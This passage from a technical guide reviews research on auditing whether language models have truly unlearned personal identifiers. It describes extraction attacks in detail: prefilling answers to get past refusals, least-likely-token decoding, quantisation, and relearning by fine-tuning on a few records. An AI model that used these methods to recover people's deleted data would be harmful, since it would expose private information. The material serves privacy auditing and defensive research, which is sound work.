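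They then made the models forget one type of identifier at a time. The forget set covered 20 people for birth years and blood types, but only five for postcodes and insurance numbers. The retain set was ten times as large and contained the same type of identifier for other people with the same first names. As a control, the team fine-tuned DeepSeek-7B on the data without the forget set.

The five treatments were gradient ascent alone, gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set (gradient difference), gradient ascent with a KL term, NPO, and fine-tuning on refusals. The paper calls the last one preference optimisation, but it uses no rejected answers and is not DPO.

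The forgetting score is the average error in the answers. It ranges from 0, if every answer is right, to 1, if every answer is as wrong as the scale allows. The last column of this table, calculated from the definitions, gives the score a model would get by guessing valid values at random.

| Identifier | Error in one answer | Score for random valid guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | Distance from the true year divided by 20, at most 1 | 0.49 |
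| Blood type | 0 if right, 1 if wrong | 0.875 |
| Postcode | Share of the six characters that are wrong | 0.93 |
| Insurance number | Single-digit edits needed to correct it, divided by 9 | about 0.86 |

A score of 1 is therefore not the ideal result. For birth years, an answer with no digits counts as the year 0 and scores 1, so a model that produces gibberish can get a higher forgetting score than a model that never saw the data. For each method, the team kept the settings with the best average of the forgetting score and accuracy on the remaining data, which favours settings that push the forgetting score above that of a model that never saw the data.

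### Recovery after gradient ascent

The models treated with the three versions of gradient ascent seemed to have forgotten nearly everything in their ordinary answers, with forgetting scores often above 0.8. After gradient ascent with a KL term, the postcode score was 1.00 and the model answered with strings of digits. When the auditor instead picked the least likely letter or digit at each position, the score fell to about 0.03, so up to 97% of the postcode data was recoverable.

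That figure counts characters, not whole postcodes, and comes from 20 questions about five people. In the paper's sample outputs, the rule recovers one person's postcode, N5J2E7, exactly after either gradient difference or gradient ascent with a KL term. After plain gradient ascent, it gets the first letter wrong, giving G5J2E7, but still recovers the other five characters.

Picking the least likely values did not change the retrained model's scores for postcodes and insurance numbers. Its scores fell slightly for blood types and rose slightly for birth years, as expected from chance in a test of this size. The trace in the treated models must therefore come from memorising the data and then unlearning it, since the retrained model had done neither.

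Longer training with gradient difference made the problem worse. The score for ordinary answers rose steadily while the score under the inverse rule fell, so a developer who watched only the answers would have kept training while the data became easier to recover. Some very high learning rates defeated the rule but severely damaged the model. With a KL term and a learning rate of 0.001, for example, the model's accuracy on the remaining data dropped almost to zero.

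### Recovery after refusal training

Fine-tuning on refusals, by contrast, doesn't directly lower the identifier's probability, so the true value can remain more likely than any other value of its type. To look for it, the auditor supplies the start of an ordinary answer, which gets past the refusal, and picks the most likely valid token at each position.

| Identifier | DeepSeek-7B, ordinary answers | DeepSeek-7B, valid values only | Qwen3-8B, ordinary answers | Qwen3-8B, valid values only |
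|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| Blood type | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Postcode | 0.47 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Insurance number | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.27 |

With DeepSeek-7B, the blood type score before the audit was close to that of random guessing. Restricting the answers lowered it to 0.10, so 90% of the blood types were right. The effect on postcodes looks smaller because there was less forgetting to undo. A model that refused every question would have scored at least 0.93, so the model, which scored 0.47, must still have been disclosing many postcodes in its ordinary answers.

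The insurance numbers were the hardest to recover from DeepSeek-7B, but their score of 0.33 is still far below the 0.86 expected from guessing. The rule has more chances to fail on a nine-digit number, because the model chooses each digit based on the ones before it.

### Why NPO resisted better

After NPO, the models gave fluent answers with wrong values. For example, one gave 1981 as the birth year of a person born in 1980. Restricting the answers to valid values and taking the most likely one lowered the scores only slightly.

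The likely reason is that NPO's updates shrink as a record becomes less probable, so training can leave the true value's probability among those of the alternatives instead of far below them. Differences in the amount of training don't explain the result well. NPO made fewer passes over the data than the versions of gradient ascent for postcodes (20, against 80 to 180), but it made the most passes of any method for blood types.

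NPO's score of 0.55 for birth years is close to the 0.49 that a model with no knowledge of them would get from random valid guesses, though Hu and colleagues interpret it as a sign of incomplete forgetting. The versions of gradient ascent scored higher on this measure partly because they produced nonsense.

In a wider search for postcodes and insurance numbers, the team kept the $N$ most likely valid sequences at each step, instead of only one, and measured how far the closest of the final $N$ was from the true value. With ten or more candidates, it was consistently closer than the closest of $N$ random guesses. The model therefore still seemed to favour values that resembled the true one, although the auditor needs the right answer to know which candidate is closest. Running the same search on the retrained model would have been a better control than random guesses.

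*Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (2026) tested unlearning on models that take images as well as text. As the share of people to be forgotten grew from 5% to 20%, the models' answers contained less of the forgotten data, but Exposure increased. Exposure usually measures how highly a model ranks the true value among the possible ones. An audit therefore has to look for values that are too likely as well as too unlikely.

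### Storing the weights at lower precision

Quantisation means storing each weight with fewer bits, so that the model needs less memory. Developers usually train with 16 or more bits per weight, and many people run open models at 4 bits. The simplest method rounds each weight $w$ in a group to the nearest multiple of a step size $\Delta$:

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

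where $N$ is the number of bits. If the largest weight in the group is 200, the step is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. An unlearning run that moves a weight from 3 to 5 makes no difference at 4 bits, because both values round to 0.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that this rounding can undo unlearning. They trained models to forget BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. Models treated with methods that also protected their other abilities retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference.

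In one result for the novels, the score for reproducing the text was 13.0 out of 100 after gradient ascent with a KL term, and rounding to 4 bits raised it to 75.6. As controls, the original model scored 85.3 at 4 bits and the retrained model 13.6, so rounding had brought the treated model most of the way back to the original.

Hu and colleagues found almost no such effect. These are their forgetting scores for insurance numbers:

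| Test | Gradient ascent | Gradient difference | Gradient ascent with KL term | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers, 16 bits | 0.87 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Ordinary answers, 4 bits | 0.87 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Least likely digits, 16 bits | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| Least likely digits, 4 bits | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

Rounding to 4 bits hardly changed the ordinary answers, but it made the insurance numbers harder to recover with the inverse rule. The rule depends on small differences between very low probabilities, which rounding probably disturbed. Hu and colleagues write that combining rounding with their decoding rules improves recovery, but the improvement is mainly over rounding alone. An audit of only the 4-bit version would have missed most of what the 16-bit version revealed.

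Hu and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier finding to the nature of personal data. The size of the weight changes is another plausible reason, since larger changes are more likely to survive rounding. Hu and colleagues trained adapters at learning rates of 0.0002 to 0.001, at least 20 times the highest rate that Zhang, Wang and colleagues list for three common unlearning benchmarks.

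Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, tested this explanation by unlearning with adapters at high learning rates and merging them into the model before rounding. With NPO and a KL term, the score for reproducing the novels was 16.8 before rounding and 17.0 after it. But rounding didn't restore the text when they trained all the weights at low rates either. The score fell from 51.4 to 38.7, perhaps because that training had removed so little of the text. The results fit the explanation but don't show that adapters made the difference.

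The result also depends on which weights the software rounds. In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) simulated 4-bit rounding in models with separate adapters. For models unlearned with gradient ascent, the rounding raised accuracy on forgotten answers from 2.8% to 26.2%. When they merged the adapter into the model and used a standard 4-bit format, accuracy fell from 7.0% to 1.4%. The simulation may be unreliable, since its 8-bit version gave zero accuracy even for models that had forgotten almost nothing.

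A developer can estimate the risk before release by measuring what share of the changed weights still differ from the original after rounding. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) calls this share the bin-change fraction and raises it by concentrating larger changes in selected layers. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports another approach that reduces recovery under two common 4-bit quantization methods.

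The quantised model needs its own controls, because rounding also damages a model's general abilities. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) point out in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* that this damage can lower a score based on matching words, and the lower score then looks like better forgetting. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) used such a score on many treated models in *OpenUnlearning* and found no clear tendency for it to jump after quantisation.

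### Conditions that favoured the auditor

The people in Hu and colleagues' experiment were invented, and the models had memorised their data completely after 30 passes over four wordings of every question. A model may have memorised a phone number from a few web pages much less strongly. Unlearning could still push that number's probability below those of the alternatives, but nobody has measured how often this happens with real pretraining data.

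The auditor also knew the format of each identifier and the exact wording that came before it. Postcodes and insurance numbers suit this approach because each position has at most 26 options. A surname or a street has no short list of options, so an auditor would have to compare it with a set of plausible alternatives. The auditor also needs some knowledge of the treatment to choose between the most likely and least likely value, although an attacker without that knowledge can try both.

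According to the paper, the restriction allowed only birth years from 1970 to 2005, but the sample outputs include 2085 and 2070. The software must have allowed other years in at least some cases, so the guessing rate of 0.49 is a less exact guide to the birth-year scores.

DPO has not been tested with these rules. Its loss, like that of gradient ascent, keeps falling as the rejected answer becomes less likely, so it could leave the same trace. The earlier analysis of masked pairs suggests the trace might be uneven. If training mainly lowers the probability of the identifier's first token, that token would be abnormally unlikely while the later ones remained the most likely choices. Always picking the least likely token or always picking the most likely one would then fail, and an auditor would need to examine each position separately.

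### Running the check

A developer who knows the true values doesn't need to reconstruct them. It is enough to measure how much they stand out:

1. For each identifier, list the valid tokens at each position. For names and addresses, prepare at least 100 alternatives of the same kind and similar length.
2. Give the model the question and the start of the answer, followed by the true tokens up to the position being checked.
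3. Record the true token's rank among the valid ones, and the difference between its log-probability and their average.
4. Repeat this with the original model and a retrained one, using the same wording.
5. Repeat it on each version that users will receive, including any quantised one.

The check needs the probabilities of all valid tokens, so a hosted service that returns only the few most likely ones is not enough.

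In a retrained model, the true digit should rank last about one time in ten. Across 100 separate digits, we would expect about 10 last places, with a standard deviation of 3. Twenty last places would be strong evidence that the treatment had overshot, and twenty first places would suggest that it had not suppressed the digits enough. Rewordings of a question about the same digit don't count as separate evidence. Hu and colleagues' five postcodes contain only 15 separate digits, which is enough to detect a large effect but not a small one.

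The size of the gap matters as well as the rank, because some digit always comes last. In the example at the start of this section, a probability of 0.08 for that digit would be unremarkable, but 0.000001 would stand out. The retrained model may also give some values higher probabilities than others, particularly if many people share them. In the image-and-text experiment by Sun and colleagues, 41 of the 60 people took no medication, so a model with no information about the person could be right 68% of the time by always giving that answer.

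Comparing the probability of the true value with those of alternatives is more informative than looking at it alone. Lee and colleagues tested 20 measures on models trained with and without the data to be forgotten. For each measure, they calculated the chance that it would rank a model trained on the data above one that was not, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The result was 0.82 for the probability of the right answer and 0.95 for the truth ratio, which compares that probability with those of wrong answers.

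If retraining is too expensive, the developer can use the controls from the baseline audit, which are the model from before fine-tuning or, for pretraining data, invented people. Asking the treated model about invented people shows the normal range of probabilities for valid values, and the probability of a real identifier should fall within that range.

Even unremarkable probabilities don't prove removal, because the model's internal layers may still encode the identifier. Lee and colleagues test for this by copying a treated model's hidden states, one layer at a time, into the original model. If the original model can still predict the identifier from them, the treated model still encodes it. Their score is 1 if the copied states lower the identifier's log-probability as much as a retrained model's states do, and 0 if they don't lower it at all. This score was better than any of the other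 measures at distinguishing models that had seen the data from models that hadn't, at 0.97, but calculating it requires a retrained model.

One retrained model may not be enough for comparison, since two training runs on the same data produce different hidden states. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) therefore compares treated models with the normal variation between retrained ones. Several methods brought accuracy on the forgotten data close to zero but left the models' hidden states well outside that variation.

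The developer should also restrict access to the untreated model. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* describes an attack that extracts deleted data by comparing output probabilities from before and after unlearning. The attack works even if the developer has retrained the model from scratch. Anyone who has kept a copy of earlier open weights can make that comparison.

If the true values cluster in last place, more training of the same kind will probably strengthen the trace. It is better to return to an earlier checkpoint or use a method with a fixed target, such as UnDial, and then repeat the check.

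## Checking whether examples or further fine-tuning bring the data back

An auditor can use two further tests to look for identifiers that a treated model still holds but doesn't reveal in its ordinary answers and probabilities. In the milder test, the auditor puts a few real records in the prompt as examples and then asks for other people's records. In the relearning test, the auditor fine-tunes the treated model on a few records and checks whether others come back.

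### How the relearning test works

Suppose a developer has treated a model to make it forget the phone numbers of 1,000 people, including Marta Ilves. An auditor fine-tunes the model on the numbers of 50 of the others and then asks for hers. Those 50 records don't contain her number, so if the model now gives it, the weights must still have stored it after the treatment. The test often works because the treatment has trained the model to withhold phone numbers in general, and fine-tuning on 50 of them weakens that tendency for the other 950 too.

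Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, put this reasoning on a formal footing. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, and $U(\theta)$ the model's weights after unlearning. The treatment has removed the answer if

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Put differently, if Marta's number had been a different one, the treated weights would not be predictably different. Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it. They split the forget set at random into two parts, unlearn both, fine-tune on the first part and measure accuracy on the second. High accuracy shows that the information was still there. Low accuracy is weaker evidence, since a treatment that hid each fact in a different part of the network might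 pass the test without removing anything.

The test is valid only if the first part of the forget set doesn't help the model guess the second. Hu and colleagues point out that insurance numbers meet this condition because nobody can infer one person's number from another's. Email addresses often don't, because a model can learn the pattern for a company's addresses from fifty of them.

Fine-tuning can also teach subtler patterns. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, took Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU's invented author biographies were written. They fine-tuned it on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about some of these authors. Its accuracy on questions about the other authors rose significantly, although it had never seen anything about them. An auditor who got this result from a treated model might conclude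 that the treatment had failed.

The retrained model therefore has to go through the same fine-tuning, with the same records, learning rate and number of passes, and so does the untreated model. If $a$ is the share of the remaining records that each model then gives correctly, the share of memorised data that is still recoverable is roughly

$$\frac{a_{\text{treated}} - a_{\text{retrained}}}{a_{\text{untreated}} - a_{\text{retrained}}}$$

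With 40% for the treated model, 60% for the untreated model and 10% for the retrained model, the result is 0.6. A value near zero means the treated model is no easier to restore than one that never saw the data.

A prompt can bring in new information too. Feng and colleagues examine an attack that searches for a 100-token string which, placed before any question, makes a treated model answer correctly. In earlier work the attack had reached about 55% accuracy on some 1,300 four-option questions. Storing that many answers takes about 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits, and 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 1,500, so the string could in principle contain the answers itself. The risk is greater with short identifiers, since three digits of a phone number take only 10 bits, less than a single token can carry. An auditor who optimises a prompt against the true values may therefore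 be recovering them from the prompt rather than the model. Using other people's records as ordinary examples avoids this problem.

### Nineteen methods on the Enron emails

In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on 19 unlearning methods. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on Enron emails and news articles, and trained a control model on the news articles alone. They extracted pairs of a person and an identifier, such as an email address, from the emails. The published percentages imply about 4,100 pairs.

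In the main experiment, the developer knew of only a fifth of the pairs, about 820, and treated the model on those. This is realistic, because nobody can find every identifier in a large body of text. The table gives the share of these known identifiers that each model disclosed, first in answer to a plain question, then with examples in the prompt, and then after fine-tuning on 50 records. The figures for the untreated and retrained models cover all the pairs. The last column gives each model's score on questions about the news articles.

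| Model | Plain question | Examples in the prompt | After fine-tuning | Passes over the 50 records | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 14.5% | 29.9% | 60.6% | 3 | 27.4 |
| Retrained | 0.02% | 5.0% | 13.1% | 3 | 26.7 |
| DPO | 0% | 30.6% | 66.0% | 10 | 10.0 |
| NPO | 0.5% | 0.2% | 56.8% | 3 | 23.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5% | 0.5% | 54.3% | 10 | 26.7 |
| RMU | 0% | 0% | 18.3% | 10 | 8.4 |
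| Fine-tuning on "I don't know" | 16.7% | 32.6% | 67.7% | 3 | 29.0 |

After DPO, the model disclosed nothing in answer to plain questions, which is the usual check, but a few examples in the prompt brought leakage back to the level of the untreated model. DPO also cut the model's score on news questions from 27 to 10. When the developer knew half of the pairs, examples no longer brought any data back, but the DPO model's news score was zero, and fine-tuning still recovered 68% of the known identifiers.

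Examples did not bring the memorised data back after NPO, but further fine-tuning in the relearning test did. NPO's relearning result is the easiest to interpret because the NPO, untreated and retrained models were all fine-tuned for three passes over the 50 records. By the formula above, 92% of the memorised data was still recoverable.

Gradient ascent, DPO and RMU had ten passes, but no retrained Llama model had ten passes for comparison. More passes give a model more chance to recover old records and to learn how the addresses are formed. The 66% for DPO therefore doesn't show that DPO made the identifiers easier to extract than they were in the untreated model. A retrained model with ten passes might well have scored above 13%, in which case the 18% for RMU, which scrambles the model's hidden states, could be close to what retraining would give. But RMU also cut the news score to 8, and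 a model that has trouble answering any question will disclose fewer identifiers. The RMU model's general knowledge suffered much less, with accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU falling from 52.6% to 50.5%.

The fine-tuning figures also vary widely between similar runs. Training on randomly shuffled answers gave a recovery rate of 26% in one run, but 65% when the team added retained data and 62% when it used half the pairs. Chen and colleagues call the rate unstable and sensitive to the choice of records. They don't say whether the 50 records count towards the score. Even if all 50 came from the known fifth, those records could add only about six percentage points, which can't account for recovery rates above 50%.

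A second set of runs, on GPT-2 Large, shows how much the control matters. After every model had ten passes over the 50 records, the untreated model gave 46.7% of the identifiers and the retrained control gave 42.1%. With examples in the prompt, they gave 39.0% and 35.2%. Nearly everything the untreated model disclosed was therefore available to a model that had not trained on the emails, most likely because so many Enron addresses follow a pattern. With a control this high, the test is weak evidence about memorisation, although Chen and colleagues take these results as confirmation that unlearned data comes back. Gradient ascent and NPO ended well below the control, at about 23% and 19%, but their scores on news questions had fallen from 7 to 0 and 1 respectively.

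The Llama control is also imperfect, because it may have memorised some of the Enron emails in pretraining. It began as a public pretrained model, and the emails have been on the web for two decades.

### Birth dates and birthplaces of invented people

Identifiers that nobody can guess make for a cleaner comparison. Chen and colleagues repeated the tests with 424 questions about the birth dates and birthplaces of TOFU's invented authors, a fifth of which the treatment targeted. These are the shares of correct answers after fine-tuning:

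| Model | Targeted questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 26.2% | 8.8% |
| NPO | 38.1% | 17.4% |
| DPO | 32.1% | 12.4% |
| Fine-tuning on "I don't know" | 27.4% | 7.1% |

Across all the questions, the untreated model scored 41.8% and the retrained model 2.1%. Before fine-tuning, every treated model in the table except the NPO model scored 0%.

Oddly, the targeted answers came back more often than the rest, possibly because the fine-tuning records came from the targeted group. That group has only about 84 questions, so 50 of them would be more than half, and the models would have relearned those answers. Chen and colleagues don't specify where the records came from, so the figures for the other questions are safer to use. By the same formula as before, about 17% of the data in those other questions was recoverable after gradient ascent and 38% after NPO. Some of it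 had clearly survived, but far less than the Enron results would suggest.

### Forgetting spreads to other records

In the Enron experiment, unlearning a fifth of the identifiers suppressed the others almost equally. After gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on retained data, fine-tuning recovered 53.1% of the known identifiers and 53.3% of the unknown ones. Even when the developer treated only 5% of the pairs, the model revealed less than 1% of the identifiers in each group when asked plain questions.

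A short calculation explains why this can happen. A step of gradient ascent on record $i$ changes the weights by $\eta \nabla_\theta L_i$, where $L_i$ is the loss on that record and $\eta$ the learning rate. The loss on another record $j$ then changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_j \approx \eta\, \nabla_\theta L_i \cdot \nabla_\theta L_j$$

If the gradients for two records point in similar directions, training the model to forget one also makes it forget the other. All the Enron questions follow one template, so their gradients are likely to be similar. The retain set consisted of news articles and contained nothing that would train the model to keep anyone's contact details. In the SemEval competition, where the retain set contained biographies similar to those being forgotten, the best entries separated the two groups almost perfectly.

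Chen and colleagues compared the dot product of the gradients for the unknown records with how far each record's log-probability had fallen. The correlation was 0.73 for gradient ascent and 0.55 for NPO. Similarity between the models' hidden states predicted forgetting less well, with a correlation of at most 0.36. A person's position in the network of who had emailed whom was almost uncorrelated with forgetting (−0.05).

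The result for gradients is roughly what the formula predicts. The result for the email network matters more in practice, because a developer might assume that treating one person's address also covers that person's regular correspondents. One well-connected address outside the treated set scored −3.74 nats, meaning that unlearning had made it about 42 times more likely.

The team also used the gradients to choose which records to unlearn. It ranked the records by the dot product of each record's gradient with the average gradient and applied gradient ascent to the top 10%. Fine-tuning then recovered 32% of the data, about the same as after unlearning a random half of the records. Selecting records this way could save effort for a company that wants to suppress a whole class of identifiers.

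### Which layers change

Chen and colleagues compared each treated model's hidden states with the untreated model's, layer by layer, to find out where the treatments had acted. They used centred kernel alignment, a score that is 1 when two models arrange the same set of texts in the same way internally. After NPO, the score stayed above 0.98 until layer 24 of 28 and then dropped sharply. Methods that trained on replacement answers changed the hidden states very little at any depth. If the middle layers still link a person to an address and only the last few block it, a short fine-tuning run has to reverse only a small change to bring the address back.

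RMU lowered the score to 0.83 at layer 20, partly because the team had set it up to read hidden states at that layer and train only the layers from there onwards.

The team's own method, representation anchoring unlearning, moves the hidden states from a chosen layer onwards towards those of the model before it was fine-tuned on the emails. Starting at layer 20, it reduced recovery to 34% for the known records and 30% for the unknown ones, and the news score stayed at 27.7. Starting at layer 16 or 24 left recovery at 48% to 49%. The method requires a model that was not trained on the data. A developer has one only if the data entered during fine-tuning, and repeating the fine-tuning without the data may then be simpler.

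### How DPO suppresses without deleting

An earlier study had already shown how DPO can change what a model writes and leave the underlying ability in place. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained GPT-2 Medium to avoid toxic language, using pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. Part of each layer in such a model is a bank of neurons whose combined output is

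$$\sum_i \sigma(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Here $x$ is the incoming hidden state, and $\sigma$ is the neurons' activation function, not the logistic function in the DPO loss. The key vector $k_i$ determines how strongly neuron $i$ responds to $x$, and the neuron then adds the value vector $v_i$ to the hidden state. The researchers found value vectors that make offensive words more likely.

DPO reduced the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208, but the value vectors for offensive words barely changed. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted the hidden state so that it no longer activated their neurons. When Lee, Bai and colleagues multiplied seven of the key vectors by ten, the neurons activated again and the toxicity score rose to 0.458.

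Yang, Sondej and colleagues found this explanation incomplete in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). To isolate the effect of the toxic neurons, they took an untreated model and set those neurons to their post-DPO activity levels. In four models, this accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of the fall in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts in activity across all the neurons, including some that promote harmless language. The two studies differ on which neurons matter, but in both, DPO barely altered the weights. The value vectors before and after training had a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means an identical direction.

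*MetaSteer* (2026) describes DPO's effect more simply, as approximately a shift of the hidden state along one direction. If privacy training has the same effect, a few examples that shift the state back would restore many identifiers at once, which would fit the DPO results on the Enron emails. But none of these three accounts covers memorised identifiers. Toxicity is a general tendency in which a few neurons play a visible part, and a single phone number may be stored differently.

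### Pretraining data is harder to remove

Deeb and Roger applied their test to Llama 3 8B after treating it with gradient difference, RMU or training on wrong answers. Each dataset had five groups of 157 facts. They unlearned all five groups, fine-tuned on four and tested on the fifth with multiple-choice questions. Three of the datasets covered facts the model had learned in pretraining, such as the years of major 20th-century events. For these, every treated model recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same fine-tuning.

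That ratio somewhat overstates the recovery, because guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, but the treatments had evidently removed little. Stronger unlearning didn't help much, since fine-tuning still brought back most of the event dates even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on retained questions to 25%.

The fourth dataset consisted of random birth years for invented people, which the model learned through fine-tuning. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, further fine-tuning gave a recovery rate below 35%. A model that had never seen the birth years reached 31.2% after the same further fine-tuning, so these two treatments had left almost nothing to recover. RMU still had a high recovery rate, although it was the most resistant method in the Enron experiment. A method's ranking on one kind of data may therefore not carry over to another.

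Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse, and warn that tests on fine-tuned data can make unlearning look more robust than it is. Most of the privacy experiments, including those on the Enron emails and the invented biographies, first fine-tune the data into a model, so their results may be too optimistic for personal data learned in pretraining, such as a phone number from the web.

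In a further experiment, Deeb and Roger tested whether relearning can uncover data that a model hides person by person. They trained the birthdays into the first half of the network's layers and then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half, so the first half certainly still contained the information. They used other people's birthdays as the retain set to discourage the model from hiding all birthdays alike. Unlearning reduced accuracy on the forgotten birthdays to 35%, and fine-tuning on some of these birthdays raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

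Fine-tuning on data outside the forget set can also restore unlearned knowledge. Feng and colleagues describe an experiment on a model that had unlearned hazardous biology with RMU. Training it on five samples from the retain set raised its accuracy on the forgotten questions from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original 64.4%. This is stronger evidence of suppression than recovery after training on the forgotten records, because five unrelated samples can hardly have taught the model the answers. Zhang and Mireshghallah found that reinforcement learning on unrelated facts can also increase leakage.

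In tests by Feng and colleagues, models usually needed fewer samples to recover when the fine-tuning data had the same format as the unlearning data, for instance when both were multiple-choice questions. An audit that uses only one format may therefore miss data that another would bring back.

Data that often occurs together is easier to recover after unlearning. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), researchers repeated a made-up pair of names, Anthony Mark, throughout the text to be forgotten. After unlearning, they fine-tuned the model on text that contained only "Anthony" and checked whether it would produce "Mark". The more often the pair had occurred, the more easily the model produced "Mark" again. A phone number that appears beside its owner's name on many pages may be exposed in the same way, since anyone can fine-tune a public model on text that mentions the name.

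Relearning is generally a harder test than prompting. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) reports that relearning was substantially more aggressive than prompt-based attacks on a 3-billion-parameter model treated to make it forget fictional authors. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) says studies consistently find that relearning can quickly restore a significant part of the data. The survey also mentions a different outcome, in which models begin to systematically avoid the forgotten subject, even when the prompt supplies the context.

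### Methods built to resist relearning

One group of methods prepares the model for later changes to its weights. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) explains that NPO leaves a model at a sharp minimum of the unlearning loss, where a small movement of the weights is enough to reverse the forgetting. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for a flatter region by training against the most damaging small change $\delta$:

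$$\min_\theta \left[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \rho} \mathcal{L}_F(\theta + \delta) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_R(\theta) \right]$$

where $\mathcal{L}_F$ is the unlearning loss, $\mathcal{L}_R$ the loss on retained data, $\rho$ the largest change considered and $\lambda$ a weight. When Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, compared SAM with other defences, its benefits were inconsistent and often came at a cost in ability.

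Their own approach starts from the directions in which a model's hidden states vary. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation across records, and a long tail of minor ones accounts for the rest. Ordinary unlearning changes mainly the dominant directions. Under simplifying assumptions, Xiao and colleagues derive the share of the change along direction $k$ that relearning undoes:

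$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction, $T$ the number of fine-tuning steps and $c$ a constant. If relearning has undone 90% of the change along one direction, it has undone only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), therefore removes the dominant directions from the hidden states before computing the unlearning loss.

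They tested it on Llama 3.1 8B with Deeb and Roger's procedure. These are some of the results for the years of historical events, where guessing gives about 25%:

| Treatment | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 33.0% | 64.3% | 56.8% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.0% | 51.5% | 60.8% |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 29.0% | 49.5% | 61.5% |
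| MLP Breaking with CIR | 32.7% | 39.4% | 64.6% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 30.9% | 63.8% |

MLP Breaking trains the neurons' output to have as little as possible in common with the original output. Collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR), an earlier technique, removes the dominant directions from each gradient instead of from the loss. CIR accounts for more of the improvement than MCU does. The combination leaves accuracy after relearning not far above guessing and reduces general ability only slightly, which is the most promising result against this test on pretraining data. Xiao and colleagues did not try it on personal data. They believe the minor directions store what is specific to each record, and if so, the approach should suit identifiers well.

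*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) makes erasing internal representations part of preference training. It targets toxic language, but its tests would suit a privacy audit. One test fine-tunes the treated model on 10 examples from the forget set, and another on 1,000 from the retain set. A third leaves the weights unchanged, calculates the average shift that unlearning made to the hidden states, and cancels that shift while the model is running.

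Training a new model on the treated model's outputs, known as distillation, takes more compute. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that a model can match a clean model's outputs and still relearn the removed material quickly. They trained a small model on English and Korean text and a clean model on English alone. They trained the first model further until its output probabilities matched the clean model's almost perfectly in both languages. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the first learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights on the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the clean one.

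In practice there is no clean model to copy, so the developer unlearns first and then distils the result into a model with random weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues found that this also slowed relearning considerably. To save computing power, they tried starting from a damaged copy of the treated model instead:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{treated}} + \alpha \beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale and $\alpha$ determines how much of the treated model is lost. With α at 0 nothing changes, and with α and β both at 1 the weights are completely random. At its strongest setting, the method resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computing cost.

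That is still far too expensive for single erasure requests. It makes more sense for a company that already distils its large models into smaller ones, because the company could apply the privacy treatment before distilling instead of afterwards. The experiments removed whole abilities, such as Korean or multiplication, rather than individual records. A distilled model also copies its teacher's probabilities, so if the treatment has made Marta's number conspicuously unlikely, the new model may well learn that too.

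## What later training and further deletions do to the remaining data

Developers keep changing a model after approving its privacy treatment. They fine-tune it for new tasks, add new data and delete more records on request. Any of these changes can make identifiers easier to extract, including those of people unconnected to the change, so an audit is valid only for the version tested.

### Reinforcement learning on unrelated facts

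After measuring how many Enron addresses three ordinary chat models gave away, Zhang and Mireshghallah trained the same models on 1,052 short factual questions and measured again. None of the questions involved an email address. The training was reinforcement learning: the model wrote 16 answers to each question, and software gave 1 point to an answer containing the right fact, 0.1 to any other answer and 0 to a blank. The method then compares each answer's score $r_i$ with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the 16 scores:

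$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

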